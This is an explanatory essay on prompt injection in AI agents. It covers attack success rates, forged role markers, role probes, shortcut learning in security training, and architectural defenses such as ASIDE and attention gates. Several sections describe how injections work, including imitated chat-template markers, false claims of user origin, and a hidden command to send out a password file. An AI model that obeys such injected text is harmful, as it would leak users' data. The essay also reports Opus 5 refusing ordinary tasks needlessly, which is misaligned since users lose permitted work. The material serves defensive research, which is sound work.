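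In an exercise modeled on a public competition from late 2025, GPT-Red could test injections on GPT-5.6 before submitting one, and its average attack success rate was below 4%. This rate is averaged over attempts, so it can't be compared with SecPO's 8.8% of tasks. When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human attacks from that competition, none succeeded, but replayed attacks don't adapt to the model. On harder sets of attacks and tasks held out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time. Some of the failures were grading errors, and the tests didn't include OpenAI's safeguards around the model.

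Anthropic's figures depend heavily on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported results from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 injection attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

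Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios, though the true success rate could still be as high as 2.8%. On a general benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Some of this security may come from refusing too much. When Chen's team ran Opus 5 on DTaP, it had an ASR of only 2.2% but completed 58.2% of users' tasks, compared with 74.5% for the SecPO model. On AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, which contain no attacks, Opus 5 completed 70.0% and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen's team reviewed the failures and found that needless refusals explained much of the gap.

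According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on this older model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the rate would be 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after a hundred. The lower observed rates suggest that some situations are much harder to attack than others, and that retrying helps an attacker mostly in the easier ones.

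### An agent that reads thousands of pages

The risk to an agent depends on how many hostile pages it reads and how good their injections are. An ASR of 8.8% does not mean that 8.8% of all pages will take over the agent, because most pages contain no injection, and few injections come from someone who has made 800 attempts.

Suppose the recruiting firm's assistant reads 5,000 profiles in a month, and one in a thousand contains a carefully refined injection. If each of those five injections has an 8% chance of working, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. At 2% each, it is about 10%. If one profile in a hundred contains an injection, the chances rise to about 98% and 64%.

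This calculation treats the injections as independent, but they may not be. Job seekers share tricks, and a line that works on one recruiter's assistant will probably work on others built on the same model. Hundreds of candidates could then paste the same line into their profiles, and the firm would see either no successful injections or a great many.

An attack success rate of a few percent is tolerable if the worst outcome is a recipe in an email, especially if the recruiter reads the email before sending it. It is much too high if the assistant can send the firm's candidate database to an outside address without approval. Cutting the rate from 79% to 9% makes such an assistant much safer, but the firm still has to limit what the assistant can do after an injection succeeds.

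## Whether the model goes by the role marker or by how the text sounds

The SecPO model resists most injections that an automated search can find, but this does not show whether it relies on the input marker, as premise 4 requires, or on the wording of the text.

Three faults can let an injection work despite the role labels. In forgery, the candidate's text produces a real marker, so the model receives the line about flan as a genuine message from the recruiter. In misperception, the markers are correct, but the model processes the line as the recruiter's words because it sounds like a request. In the third case, the model correctly processes the line as tool output but follows it anyway, despite its low rank. Better software can stop forgery, but the other two faults are in the model and require different kinds of training.

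### Forged markers

A well-built harness prevents forgery by converting the candidate's profile into ordinary tokens before adding any reserved ones. A poorly built one pastes its own markers and the profile into a single string, then converts that string with a tokenizer set to recognize reserved tokens. Any marker text in the profile then becomes the same reserved token as the harness's own marker. Training cannot protect the model in this case, because its input is identical to one in which the recruiter actually sent a second message.

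In *Separator Injection Attack*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four small models two harmless tasks in one user message. On average, the models somewhat favored the first task. When the researchers put another user marker between the tasks, the later task took priority 95.6% of the time, and the models mostly dropped the earlier one. A forged marker can therefore make a model drop the recruiter's request as well as follow the attacker's.

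In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) tested agents by putting injections into tool output in three AgentDojo settings (Slack, travel booking and banking) and surrounding them with imitations of the target model's own role markers. The average attack success rate over six open-weight models rose from 5.18% to 32.05%. They also tried markers copied from other models' formats, and the last column gives the most successful of these for each target.

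| Target model | Plain injection, ASR (%) | Imitation of its own markers, ASR (%) | Best imitation of another model's markers, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 17.5 | 54.8 | 47.0 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.3 | 51.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama-4 | 1.0 | 17.2 | 11.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 3.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.9 | 29.3 | 15.5 |
| Grok-2 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 6.7 |

The middle column may combine two faults, since a poorly configured tokenizer can encode an exact imitation as the real marker, and the model can also mistake the imitation for one. Markers borrowed from another format test the model better, because most of them are not reserved tokens in the target's vocabulary. They still raised the success rate against GPT-oss from 0.3% to 10.8%. The large result for Qwen-3 came from Kimi-K2's markers, which closely resemble Qwen-3's own.

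Commercial models were also vulnerable, although their providers build the token sequence and keep its format secret. Markers from OpenAI's open-weight model raised the success rate of injections against GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, and Grok-2's markers raised the rate against Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more resistant. Plain injections against it succeeded 8.2% of the time, and no borrowed format raised the rate above 10.3%.

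Deleting anything that looks like a marker is hard to do reliably. When Chang and colleagues randomly altered a tenth of the characters in their imitations, the attacks still succeeded more often than plain injections on all three models they tested. A filter that searches for exact strings would miss many of these altered markers, and a looser filter would delete legitimate text, such as a programmer's notes on chat templates. Reserved tokens and careful sanitizing can guarantee that the candidate's text never becomes a real marker, but the model may still treat an imitation as one.

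### Measuring the role a model perceives

A model's replies alone rarely show whether it misidentified a role or identified it correctly but ignored that role's rank. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell therefore examined the model's internal activity with what they call role probes.

The researchers began with 250 passages of ordinary web text, none of it from chats. They put a copy of each passage in each of five roles: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning (the working that many models write before an answer). They then ran the model on all 1,250 copies and recorded its activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at a given layer. They kept only the activations for the passage, not those for the role markers.

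A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the role from one token's activations, h. For each role r, it learns a list of weights w_r and a constant b_r, and gives the probability

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_q exp(w_q · h + b_q)

where the sum runs over all the roles. The probability of the user role is the token's user score, and the other roles have scores of the same kind. Since all five copies of a passage contain the same words, the classifier can tell them apart only by the effect of the markers on the activations.

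Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, in which gpt-oss-20b reasoned and answered two questions. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning had a high average reasoning score (85%), as expected, while the user's and assistant's words scored 3% and 5%. With all the markers removed, the reasoning still scored 83%. When the whole conversation was placed inside a single user message, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text. Removing or changing the markers had almost no effect on the reasoning score, so the style of the text was enough to produce it.

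Ye and colleagues ran the same test on four models with 200 real conversations, which is closer to prompt injection. They placed messages that people had written to chatbots first under the user marker and then under the tool marker. If a model went by the marker, its user score should have been near zero under the tool marker.

| Model | User score under user marker (%) | User score under tool marker (%) | Tool score under tool marker (%) |
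|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

Moving the text to the tool role lowered its user score by only 3 to 12 points. The models' own replies were even less affected, scoring 85% to 98% as assistant text under the tool marker. So if the recruiting firm has one agent read profiles and send summaries to another agent built on the same model, the second agent may process a summary much like its own earlier words, even when the harness labels it as tool output.

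### From scores to successful attacks

To test whether these scores matter for security, Ye and colleagues asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to send a file of passwords to an outside address. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it in 212 ways. Some versions claimed that the command came from the user, some claimed that it came from another source, and some made no claim. They computed the user score only over the words of the command.

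Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest. Versions that claimed to come from the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. So a false claim about the source, written in ordinary words, had an effect similar to that of a real marker. The user score still predicted success after controlling for the claimed role, so it measured more than whether the text claimed to come from the user.

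In a separate jailbreak that imitated a model's own reasoning, rewording the same argument in a different style cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues point to reports of Claude writing something in its own reply that sounds like a user's command, then treating it as a real instruction in a later turn. An agent that needs permission before paying for or deleting something could then act on approval that no person gave.

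### Do the probes only detect style?

A classifier that had only learned to recognize writing styles would also give high reasoning scores to text that reads like reasoning, whatever its role marker. If the probes did only that, their scores would not be evidence of how the model uses roles.

The probes could not have learned to identify roles from style alone, because every training passage appears under all five role markers. A probe that relied only on style would be right only a fifth of the time. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it did well on unseen neutral passages and also identified the roles in normal conversations. They added filler text to some copies so that the probe could not rely on a passage's distance from the start. The probes respond to the effect of the markers, and the later experiments show that style moves the activations in the same direction.

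That still doesn't fully describe what the model represents. Suppose a tool marker changes two features of the activations, and the style of a request changes only one of them. Both features predict the marker in the training data, so the probe may rely heavily on the one that style also changes. It would then misclassify a request in a web page, even though the other feature correctly marks the page as tool output and the model's later layers could in principle use it.

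Some evidence suggests that ordinary models do keep such information. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) trained a different kind of probe to separate instructions from data in prompts chosen to make word-level clues useless. Even in a model with no special architecture, the probe could separate them reliably from the activations after several layers. Ye and colleagues write that for injected text "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning the model's internal activity, but their results strongly support a narrower claim, that the models they probed do not rely on the marker alone. That is enough to make premise 4 false for those models.

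Some failures happen even when the model seems to represent the ranking correctly, as with Gemma in Kariyappa and Suh's long conversations. A stronger role signal might not help there, because Gemma's problem was in applying the ranking. This kind of failure seems to have been rare in the password-file experiment, since injections with low user scores succeeded only 2% of the time. A separate problem is that a model can correctly identify tool output and still rely too readily on its claims.

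The probed models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may differ. According to Ye and colleagues, leading closed models now mostly resist imitations of their reasoning, apparently because they have learned to discount reasoning that sounds wrong. An attacker can respond with a better imitation, and the model may also start to discount its own genuine reasoning.

### How training teaches the wrong cue

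Role markers have little effect even though developers train models on conversations with correct markers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that a model can do very well on security training without learning to use the markers.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data modeled on OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training. In their test, the system prompt limited what the assistant could do, for example by allowing general financial tips but not investment advice, and the user asked for something outside those limits. They then added a sentence canceling the limits. The model should ignore this sentence if it comes from the user, but has much more reason to follow it if it is in the system prompt.

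Before the fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system prompt. Afterward, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. The model had become less sensitive to the role and had apparently learned to refuse whenever that kind of sentence appeared. A benchmark that puts attacks only in user messages would still give it an almost perfect score.

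Wang and colleagues then built a training set with no attacks. In each of about 2,300 examples, the system message contained a task, and the user message could be read either as data for that task or as a separate request. For example, the task might be to say whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the user message would be "What if humans could live forever?" The right reply is "Hypothetical". After training on these examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct resisted 90% of one set of attempts to extract its system prompt, up from 10%.

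When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's replies hardly changed, because it was following certain types of task wherever they appeared. They then added swapped examples to the training set, in which the user's text was still treated as data. Resistance rose from 33% to 96% on a harder set of extraction attempts, and from 33% to 72% on attempts to obtain a forbidden reply.

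The improved model had learned another shortcut, which was to give special authority to whatever was closest to the start of the text. If the system prompt began with a few general sentences before the main instruction, the model was much more likely to obey the user. In one test, its accuracy fell from 100% to below 50%. Inserting empty tokens had a similar effect, as did changing only the position numbers that mark each token's place. Ye and colleagues found a related pattern with their probes. The system score fell as the text got longer, and inserting more system markers did not raise it.

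Meta-SecAlign shows signs of a similar problem. In its training examples, the legitimate request always came first, in the user role, and the injection came later, in the input role. A model could therefore partly learn to ignore requests because they come later, not because they are in the input role.

*Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B on school mathematics problems with the input role left empty. When no worked example preceded the problem, the model scored 92.2% and the undefended Llama scored 93.0%, so the defense had not damaged the model's ability to do mathematics. With one worked example, Meta-SecAlign's accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 93.7% for Llama, and it often answered the example instead of the final question.

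In three-turn conversations, text under the input role in the first turn also made the model less likely to complete requests in later turns, which contained only trusted messages. It completed 71% of the requests in the second turn and 82% in the third, while the undefended model stayed near 100%. Shilov and colleagues suggest that more varied training data, including longer conversations, might fix this.

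### Putting the role into every token

In a standard chat format, only a few tokens mark the role. A word has the same embedding whether the user typed it or it came from an untrusted web page, so the model has to infer the source from markers that may be thousands of tokens away. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible when instructions and data share one representation with no enforced separation. The proof doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, but it is a reason to look beyond the markers.

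Wang and colleagues put a gap in the position numbers between the system and user tokens. If the last system token is at position k, the first user token gets position k + 1 + d instead of k + 1, and later tokens follow in the normal order. A gap of d = 512 worked best for Llama and 256 for Google's Gemma. On the original training set, resistance to the harder extraction attempts rose from 33% to 62% for Llama and from 70% to 92% for Gemma. Resistance to attempts to obtain a forbidden reply rose less, from 33% to 37% for Llama and from 37% to 50% for Gemma. Training the embeddings of the markers themselves hardly helped Llama, which supports the idea that a signal on every token is easier to learn. For Llama, the gap alone helped less than the swapped examples.

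#### An added role vector

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, put the role directly into the embedding. They gave each token x_m a number h_m for its source: 0 for system, 1 for user, 2 for data and 3 for the model's output. The token then enters the model as

e_m = E_tok[x_m] + E_seg[h_m]

where E_tok is the usual table of token embeddings and E_seg is a new table with one learned vector per role. The word "flan" in a web page thus differs from the same word in the recruiter's request by a fixed amount, however long the page is. An attacker who controls only the text cannot change this, provided that the harness assigns the right numbers. A developer could also add separate vectors for tool results and web pages.

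Wu and colleagues report average gains in robustness of up to 15.75 percentage points on a test of injections in data and up to 18.68 points on a broader test that included attacks by users. In a later comparison by Zverev and colleagues, which used ordinary instruction data without attacks, the added vector gave no consistent benefit. Their probes separated instructions from data perfectly at the first layer, but in later layers they did so only about as well as in an ordinary model.

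Role vectors might also help against many-shot jailbreaks, in which a user's message contains a long series of invented exchanges where the assistant complies with harmful requests. Ye and colleagues found that the reasoning score of imitated reasoning rose as the model processed more of it, and they suggest that long attacks may work through a similar build-up. A role vector would mark every word of the invented replies as user text, but they did not test whether this helps.

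#### A rotation of data tokens

Zverev and colleagues' own method, ASIDE, leaves the embeddings of instructions unchanged and rotates those of data. For a token x, the model receives

- E[x] if x belongs to an instruction,
- R · E[x] if x belongs to data.

R is a fixed rotation by 90 degrees. It splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (a, b) into (−b, a). For example, (3, 1, 2, 5) becomes (−1, 3, −5, 2). The new vector has the same length as the original and is at a right angle to it. The method adds no learned parameters, but the developer has to fine-tune the model to process the rotated tokens.

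Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary instruction examples, again without attacks. They compared ASIDE with the role vector and with a standard architecture that had special markers and a prompt explaining them. Their main measure, the separation score, is high when a model follows a request if it appears in the instructions but not if it appears in the data. ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 points over the standard architecture. The average attack success rates across the six models were as follows:

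| Test of injections in data, ASR (%) | Standard architecture | Added role vector | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7 | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3 | 14.6 | 8.8 |
| StruQ, attacks at the end of the data | 45.6 | 46.2 | 28.1 |
| StruQ, attacks in new positions | 45.0 | 50.8 | 36.0 |

The averages in the last row combine very different results. ASIDE cut the rate sharply for Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, but for the other four models it cut the rate by at most about three points in three and raised it in one. Qwen3's figures for the standard architecture also varied widely between training runs. ASIDE's advantage on BIPIA's text tasks is more convincing because it appeared in all six models.

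In another experiment, Zverev and colleagues took a trained ASIDE model and removed the rotation from only the injected words, so that they were embedded as instructions. Nothing else changed, but the injection succeeded almost twice as often. The model was therefore using the role signal. It did not rely on that signal entirely, however, because some injections worked even with the correct rotation.

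ASIDE has not transferred easily to agents. Zverev and colleagues tested it only on single requests, each with a piece of data. When Shilov and colleagues adapted it to gpt-oss-20b, the model mostly stopped producing usable tool calls. It completed 10% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and almost none on three other agent benchmarks. These results are from the best of several adaptations they tried, but a rotation might work better if the developer introduced it earlier in training.

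### Gates on attention

Shilov and colleagues' alternative, Heads of Security, changes how information moves between tokens. A language model has many attention heads, small units that each control how much information to take from every earlier token. One head may help the model follow requests, while another copies names or dates. The method lets each head learn how much to reduce its attention to text from each source.

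The harness puts every token in one of three channels: trusted, untrusted or template, which is for the markers. Suppose the model is processing token n, and a head gives an earlier token j a raw score of s_j. The share of attention that token j receives is then

a_j = σ(g[c_n, c_j]) · exp(s_j) / Σ_i σ(g[c_n, c_i]) · exp(s_i)

where c_n and c_j are the channels of the two tokens, g is a learned number for that pair of channels, and σ turns it into a gate between 0 and 1. If a head would normally divide its attention equally between the recruiter's request and the flan line, gates of 1 and 0.1 change the shares to about 91% and 9%. Another head can keep its gate open to read the candidate's job history.

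For Llama-3.3-70B, the method trains only 46,080 numbers and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. If all the tokens are in the same channel, the gates cancel out and the model works exactly as before. The gates depend only on the channel, not on style or position, which may explain why the method avoided the shortcut that Meta-SecAlign learned from the same training data. On the mathematics test with one worked example, the gated Llama scored 93.2%.

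Shilov and colleagues also trained a language model to write successful injections for InjecAgent, a test of tool use. The highest attack success rate against gpt-oss-20b was 97% without a defense, 85% with Meta-SecAlign's training and 10% with gates. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. The low rates with gates may partly reflect weak attackers, because a model trained against the gates rarely succeeded and so had little to learn from. An attacker with access to the gated model's weights could still reach a 50% success rate, but this took roughly three times as much computation as it did against the other two versions. Shilov and colleagues did not compare the gates with SecPO, which adds adversarial training to an ordinary input role.

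The gates usually did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks, with one large exception. On AgentDyn, the share of tasks that Llama completed fell from 33.7% to 18.3% with the gates, while Meta-SecAlign raised it to 41.7%. The gated models were also worse at reporting attacks. When gpt-oss-20b had to summarize emails and point out any injected instructions, it flagged 11.0% of them without gates and 3.1% with them. Most gates reduce attention to untrusted text, but some increase it, and with only those switched on, the model flagged 28.2%. A recruiter might prefer an assistant that both ignores an injected instruction and mentions it, but the trained gates seem to make the model better at ignoring such instructions and somewhat worse at mentioning them.

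With gates, role probes on gpt-oss-20b's activations identified tool output much more accurately and gave injected commands lower user scores. Role perception and security therefore improved together, as Ye and colleagues' theory predicts, although the experiment did not show that one caused the other.

A gate also restricts untrusted text only while that text keeps its label. Shilov and colleagues put the model's own output in the trusted channel, so if the recruiter's assistant copies the flan line into its reasoning, the gates no longer restrict the copy. The method also needs a standard attention mechanism, so it does not directly apply to models with linear attention, a design that uses less compute and never calculates a separate weight for each earlier token.

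### Why a clean signal is not enough

An embedding that always carries the correct role gives the model something reliable to use, but it doesn't force the model to use it. A small invented model shows why. Let m be +1 under the user marker and −1 under the tool marker. Let s be +1 if the text sounds like a person's request and −1 if it sounds like a document. The model follows the text when

z = a · m + b · s

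is above zero, where a is the weight it gives to the marker and b the weight it gives to style.

In most conversations, requests are under user and documents are under tool, so s = m and z = (a + b) · m. Only the sum of the weights affects the result, so a model that goes entirely by the marker (a = 3, b = 0) fits the training data as well as one that goes entirely by style (a = 0, b = 3). On an injection, m = −1 and s = +1, so z = b − a. The first model then has z = −3 and ignores the injection, while the second has z = +3 and follows it.

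A base model also learns a great deal in pre-training about how requests, answers and documents sound, but usually little about the markers that developers add later. If b is already large when fine-tuning begins, the model soon gets most examples right, and further training does little to increase a. A role vector or a rotation makes the marker easier to use, which may be why ASIDE helped even without attacks in its training data, but the model can still learn to go by style instead.

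In mismatched examples, s = −m, so z becomes (a − b) · m and the model gives the right reply only if a is larger than b. Training needs such examples in both directions. A request under the tool role should count as data when the recruiter has only asked for a summary, and text that sounds like a web page should count as a request when the recruiter types it as one. A real model has many more cues than this one, so if training includes only requests to ignore, it can learn to ignore anything that looks like an injection or any request that comes late in the text.

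Swapped examples helped Wang and colleagues' model in this way, but the model then began relying on position. Developers can remove only the cues they think of, and Wang and colleagues warn that the process of fixing shortcuts one at a time may never end. A broader approach, based on the design of the role probes' training data, would place the same passage under every role, at random distances from the start, with a different desired reply for each role. No property of the passage could then predict its role. The training would also have to score the model's replies, not just its ability to name the role.

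A developer can use the same method as a test by moving one sentence between the system prompt, the user's message and a tool result, keeping everything else fixed, and recording whether the reply changes as it should. Wang and colleagues did something similar with GPT-3.5.

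## Many levels of trust, set when the model is run

Even a model that relied entirely on the role marker could make only the few distinctions that the roles express. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) sorts the message types in four common request formats, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google, into three effective levels of authority, with system and developer messages sharing the top one. Premise 5 is that one ranking of roles can express the trust that matters, but three levels may be too few for that.

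### Sources that share a role

Suppose the recruiting firm adds its assistant to a group chat with a partner in the firm, two recruiters and a guest from a client company. The partner writes that nobody should contact a certain candidate this week. The guest then asks the assistant to email that candidate today. Both messages have the user role, so the role gives the assistant no reason to prefer the partner's instruction.

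Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, found no separate roles for different people in the interfaces they tested, so they put everyone's messages under one user role and attached the sender's name in ordinary text. In one test, simulated employees with different jobs and authority levels made competing requests, and the model had to choose which to accept. The score, out of 100, fell for each request that the model wrongly accepted or refused. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.3, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both scored 96.9, and GPT-5.4 scored 74.4.

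So a good model can often work out who outranks whom without a new role, but acting on that ranking is harder. GPT-5.6-Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when the users agreed and 86.8% when they disagreed.

Coding agents have a similar problem with instruction files. Many of them read AGENTS.md, a file in which a project's developers explain how to build and test the code. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes how its coding agent, Codex, starts with the user's global file, then adds at most one file from each folder between the top of the project and the current folder. Codex joins the files with blank lines, and those from folders nearer the current one take precedence because they come later in the prompt. GitHub's coding agent also accepts nested AGENTS.md files, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions*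 (2025).

Ranking by position works well if the payments team needs a different test command from everyone else, but badly for a rule that should be final. If the firm's top-level file forbids testing with real candidates' data and a contractor's file two folders down allows it, the contractor's file takes precedence because it comes last.

Sub-agents, to which a main agent delegates part of its work, raise the same difficulty. The firm's assistant might have one sub-agent search public web pages and another check draft emails against employment law. Both reports come back as tool results, but only an objection from the legal checker should be able to stop an email. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) adds company databases, live data feeds and sensors to the sources that a handful of trust levels is too few to distinguish.

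### A value on every instruction

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a privilege value to each instruction instead of adding more roles. It defines an instruction as the smallest command that affects the model's behavior, so "translate to English; keep it concise" contains two instructions. The harness sets the values when it builds the prompt, following rules from the model's or application's developer, and end users do not mark anything.

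The model receives the input

x′ = M ∘ f(I₁, v₁) ∘ f(I₂, v₂) ∘ … ∘ f(I_N, v_N)

where I₁ to I_N are the instructions, v₁ to v_N are their values, f puts a tag with the value around an instruction, and ∘ joins pieces of text. M is the rule for conflicts, which comes first. It tells the model to follow as many instructions as possible, to prefer the one with more privilege where two conflict, and to prefer the later one if their values are equal.

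In the ordinal version, the values are ranks and the lower number wins. In the scalar version, the higher number wins. One task in the paper asks for a Python function that computes the nth hexagonal number, with 12 instructions about style. Four of them concern variable names:

| Instruction | Rank (lower wins) | Scalar value (higher wins) |
|---|---|---|
| Names have at least three characters | 3 | 82 |
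| Names have at least five characters | 5 | 64 |
| Names have exactly one character | 8 | 37 |
| Names have at most two characters | 11 | 10 |

With ranks, the model starts from the instruction at rank 3, so names need at least three characters. It also keeps the instruction at rank 5, since a five-character name satisfies both. The instructions at ranks 8 and 11 each conflict with the one at rank 3, so the model drops them. With scalar values, the model starts from the instruction at 82, keeps the one at 64, and drops those at 37 and 10. Either way, every name needs at least five characters, so the model has to rename the function's parameter n to something like "index".

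Scalar values are more convenient than whole-number ranks when new sources appear during a task. If a sub-agent's report belongs between sources with values of 64 and 37, the harness can give it 50. With ranks, the harness might have to renumber every source below the report.

Longer rankings also allow chains of conflicts. Suppose the firm's top instruction is to keep emails under 50 words, the second is to paste in the full job advertisement, and the third is never to mention salary, which the advertisement does. The first instruction overrides the second. The third conflicts only with the second, so it should presumably survive, which would also fit Zhang and colleagues' rule to follow as many instructions as possible. But the formula from Kariyappa and Suh also removes the third instruction, because it conflicts with the higher-ranked second instruction, even though the second has itself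 been overridden. Such chains need at least three levels, and a ranking with 12 can produce many.

### How well models follow the values

To test this, Zhang and colleagues built ManyIH-Bench, a set of 853 tasks. In 427 of them, the model solves a short programming problem under 12 style instructions, each with a different value. The other 426 adapt the prompts of 46 real agents and have up to seven levels. All the conflicts are between instructions in the same message, and none of the instructions is a disguised attack.

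The values are random, so the instruction that takes priority can be odd. In one task, a coding agent must leave at least two edge cases unsolved because the instruction to do so outranks the one to solve the problem fully. A model therefore can't do well by picking whichever instruction sounds more sensible.

A model passes a task only if it satisfies every winning instruction and, in the programming tasks, its code also passes the unit tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed by most of the 13 models.

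| Model | All tasks, ranks | All tasks, scalar values | Programming tasks, ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.7 | 46.8 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.4 | 34.1 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.1 | 33.3 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.2 | 28.8 | 51.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 42.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.6 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 53.9 |
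| GPT-5.6-sol | – | – | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 50.4 |

One mistake fails the whole task, so these scores understate how often the models follow each instruction. GPT-5.4 satisfied all six winning style instructions in 67.9% of the programming tasks. If mistakes were independent, it would have followed each instruction about 94% of the time, and Opus 5, which scored 54.1%, about 90% of the time. An assistant that handles one conflict at a time would therefore fail much less often than the scores in the table, though an error rate of 6% to 10% is still high for an agent that faces many conflicts.

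The scores on the agents' prompts are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4's results imply that it passed only about 18% of them, but each prompt has nearly 13 winning instructions on average, and following that many is difficult even without conflicts. Some of the grading was also faulty. A person reviewed 100 of the generated instructions and found the automatic check right for 81, unclear for 11 and wrong for 8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score of around 80% is attainable, but the ceiling may be lower, because 81% is the share of individual checks that were sound and a task can depend on several.

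The website for JHU CLSP's *ManyIH-Bench* contrasts GPT-5.4's 39.4% on the benchmark with a score above 99% on two-level tests. The comparison exaggerates the effect of extra levels. The paper attributes the higher score to OpenAI's report on GPT-5, an earlier model, and that score comes from different tasks, such as keeping a system prompt secret.

Newer models did no better on the programming tasks. Opus 5 was within a point of Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.6-sol was 8.4 points below GPT-5.4. The comparison isn't exact, because Zhang and colleagues had to run both newer models with more randomness than the older ones. None of these results comes from a model trained on privilege values, so they don't show how much such training could help.

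Reasoning helps a great deal. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the programming tasks with reasoning off and 60.9% with it set to high. With reasoning off, the Claude models wrote out each conflict in their replies before writing any code. Models seem to work through the values step by step, which is slower than the trained habit developers want for roles and probably easier to disrupt.

### More levels, or just more conflicts?

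Zhang and colleagues also made versions of the programming tasks with 6, 8 and 12 levels, always with six winning instructions. Six models and two increases in the number of levels gave 12 comparisons, and accuracy fell in 11 of them. From 6 to 12 levels, it fell by 6.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 24.1 points for Sonnet 4.6.

The number of instructions and conflicts rose together with the number of levels, so the decline doesn't show that models find twelve levels harder than two. The six-level version had no conflicts, so a model could ignore the values and still pass. A cleaner test would keep the same 12 instructions and conflicts but use only two values, one for all the winning instructions and one for all the losing ones. If models did much better on that version, the extra levels would be the cause of the decline.

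Two other experiments varied the numbers but not the order. Switching the programming tasks from ranks to scalar values lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 8.4 points and Opus 4.6's by 8.0, but raised Qwen3.5-122B's by 5.9. The Qwen model gained because its code passed more unit tests, though it became slightly worse at style. The switch also reverses whether high or low numbers take priority, so it isn't clear whether the notation or the direction caused these changes.

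In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues shifted each scalar value by up to three without changing the order. No model's average accuracy changed by more than 4.7 points. But for five of the six models, at least 8% of tasks changed from pass to fail or the reverse, and for GPT-5.4 the share was 16.4%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, a developer who renumbers a policy without changing its meaning should test the agent again.

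### What a privilege value leaves open

Giving the line about flan the lowest value in the prompt would not stop the assistant from including a recipe, because the line contradicts no other instruction and the rule is to follow as many instructions as possible. Zhang and colleagues avoid relying on values here by adding them to the existing roles, so that the model ranks instructions by role first and uses values only to rank those within the same role. Their scheme therefore still needs a tool role, or something like it, whose text the model does not obey by default.

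The tags are also ordinary text, so a candidate could type one with a very high value. Chang and colleagues' results with imitation markers suggest that some models would treat the forged tag as real. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the risk and leave it to later research. Their tasks contain no attackers, so a high score on the benchmark would show that a model follows values from a trustworthy harness, but not that the model is secure. A developer could make the tags harder to forge by training a model on reserved tokens that enclose an ordinary number.

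The size of the gap between two values doesn't matter either. An instruction at 82 overrides one at 81 as fully as it overrides one at 10. Two recruiters at 60 cannot together override a manager at 61, and the rule does not tell the model to ask before choosing when the gap is narrow.

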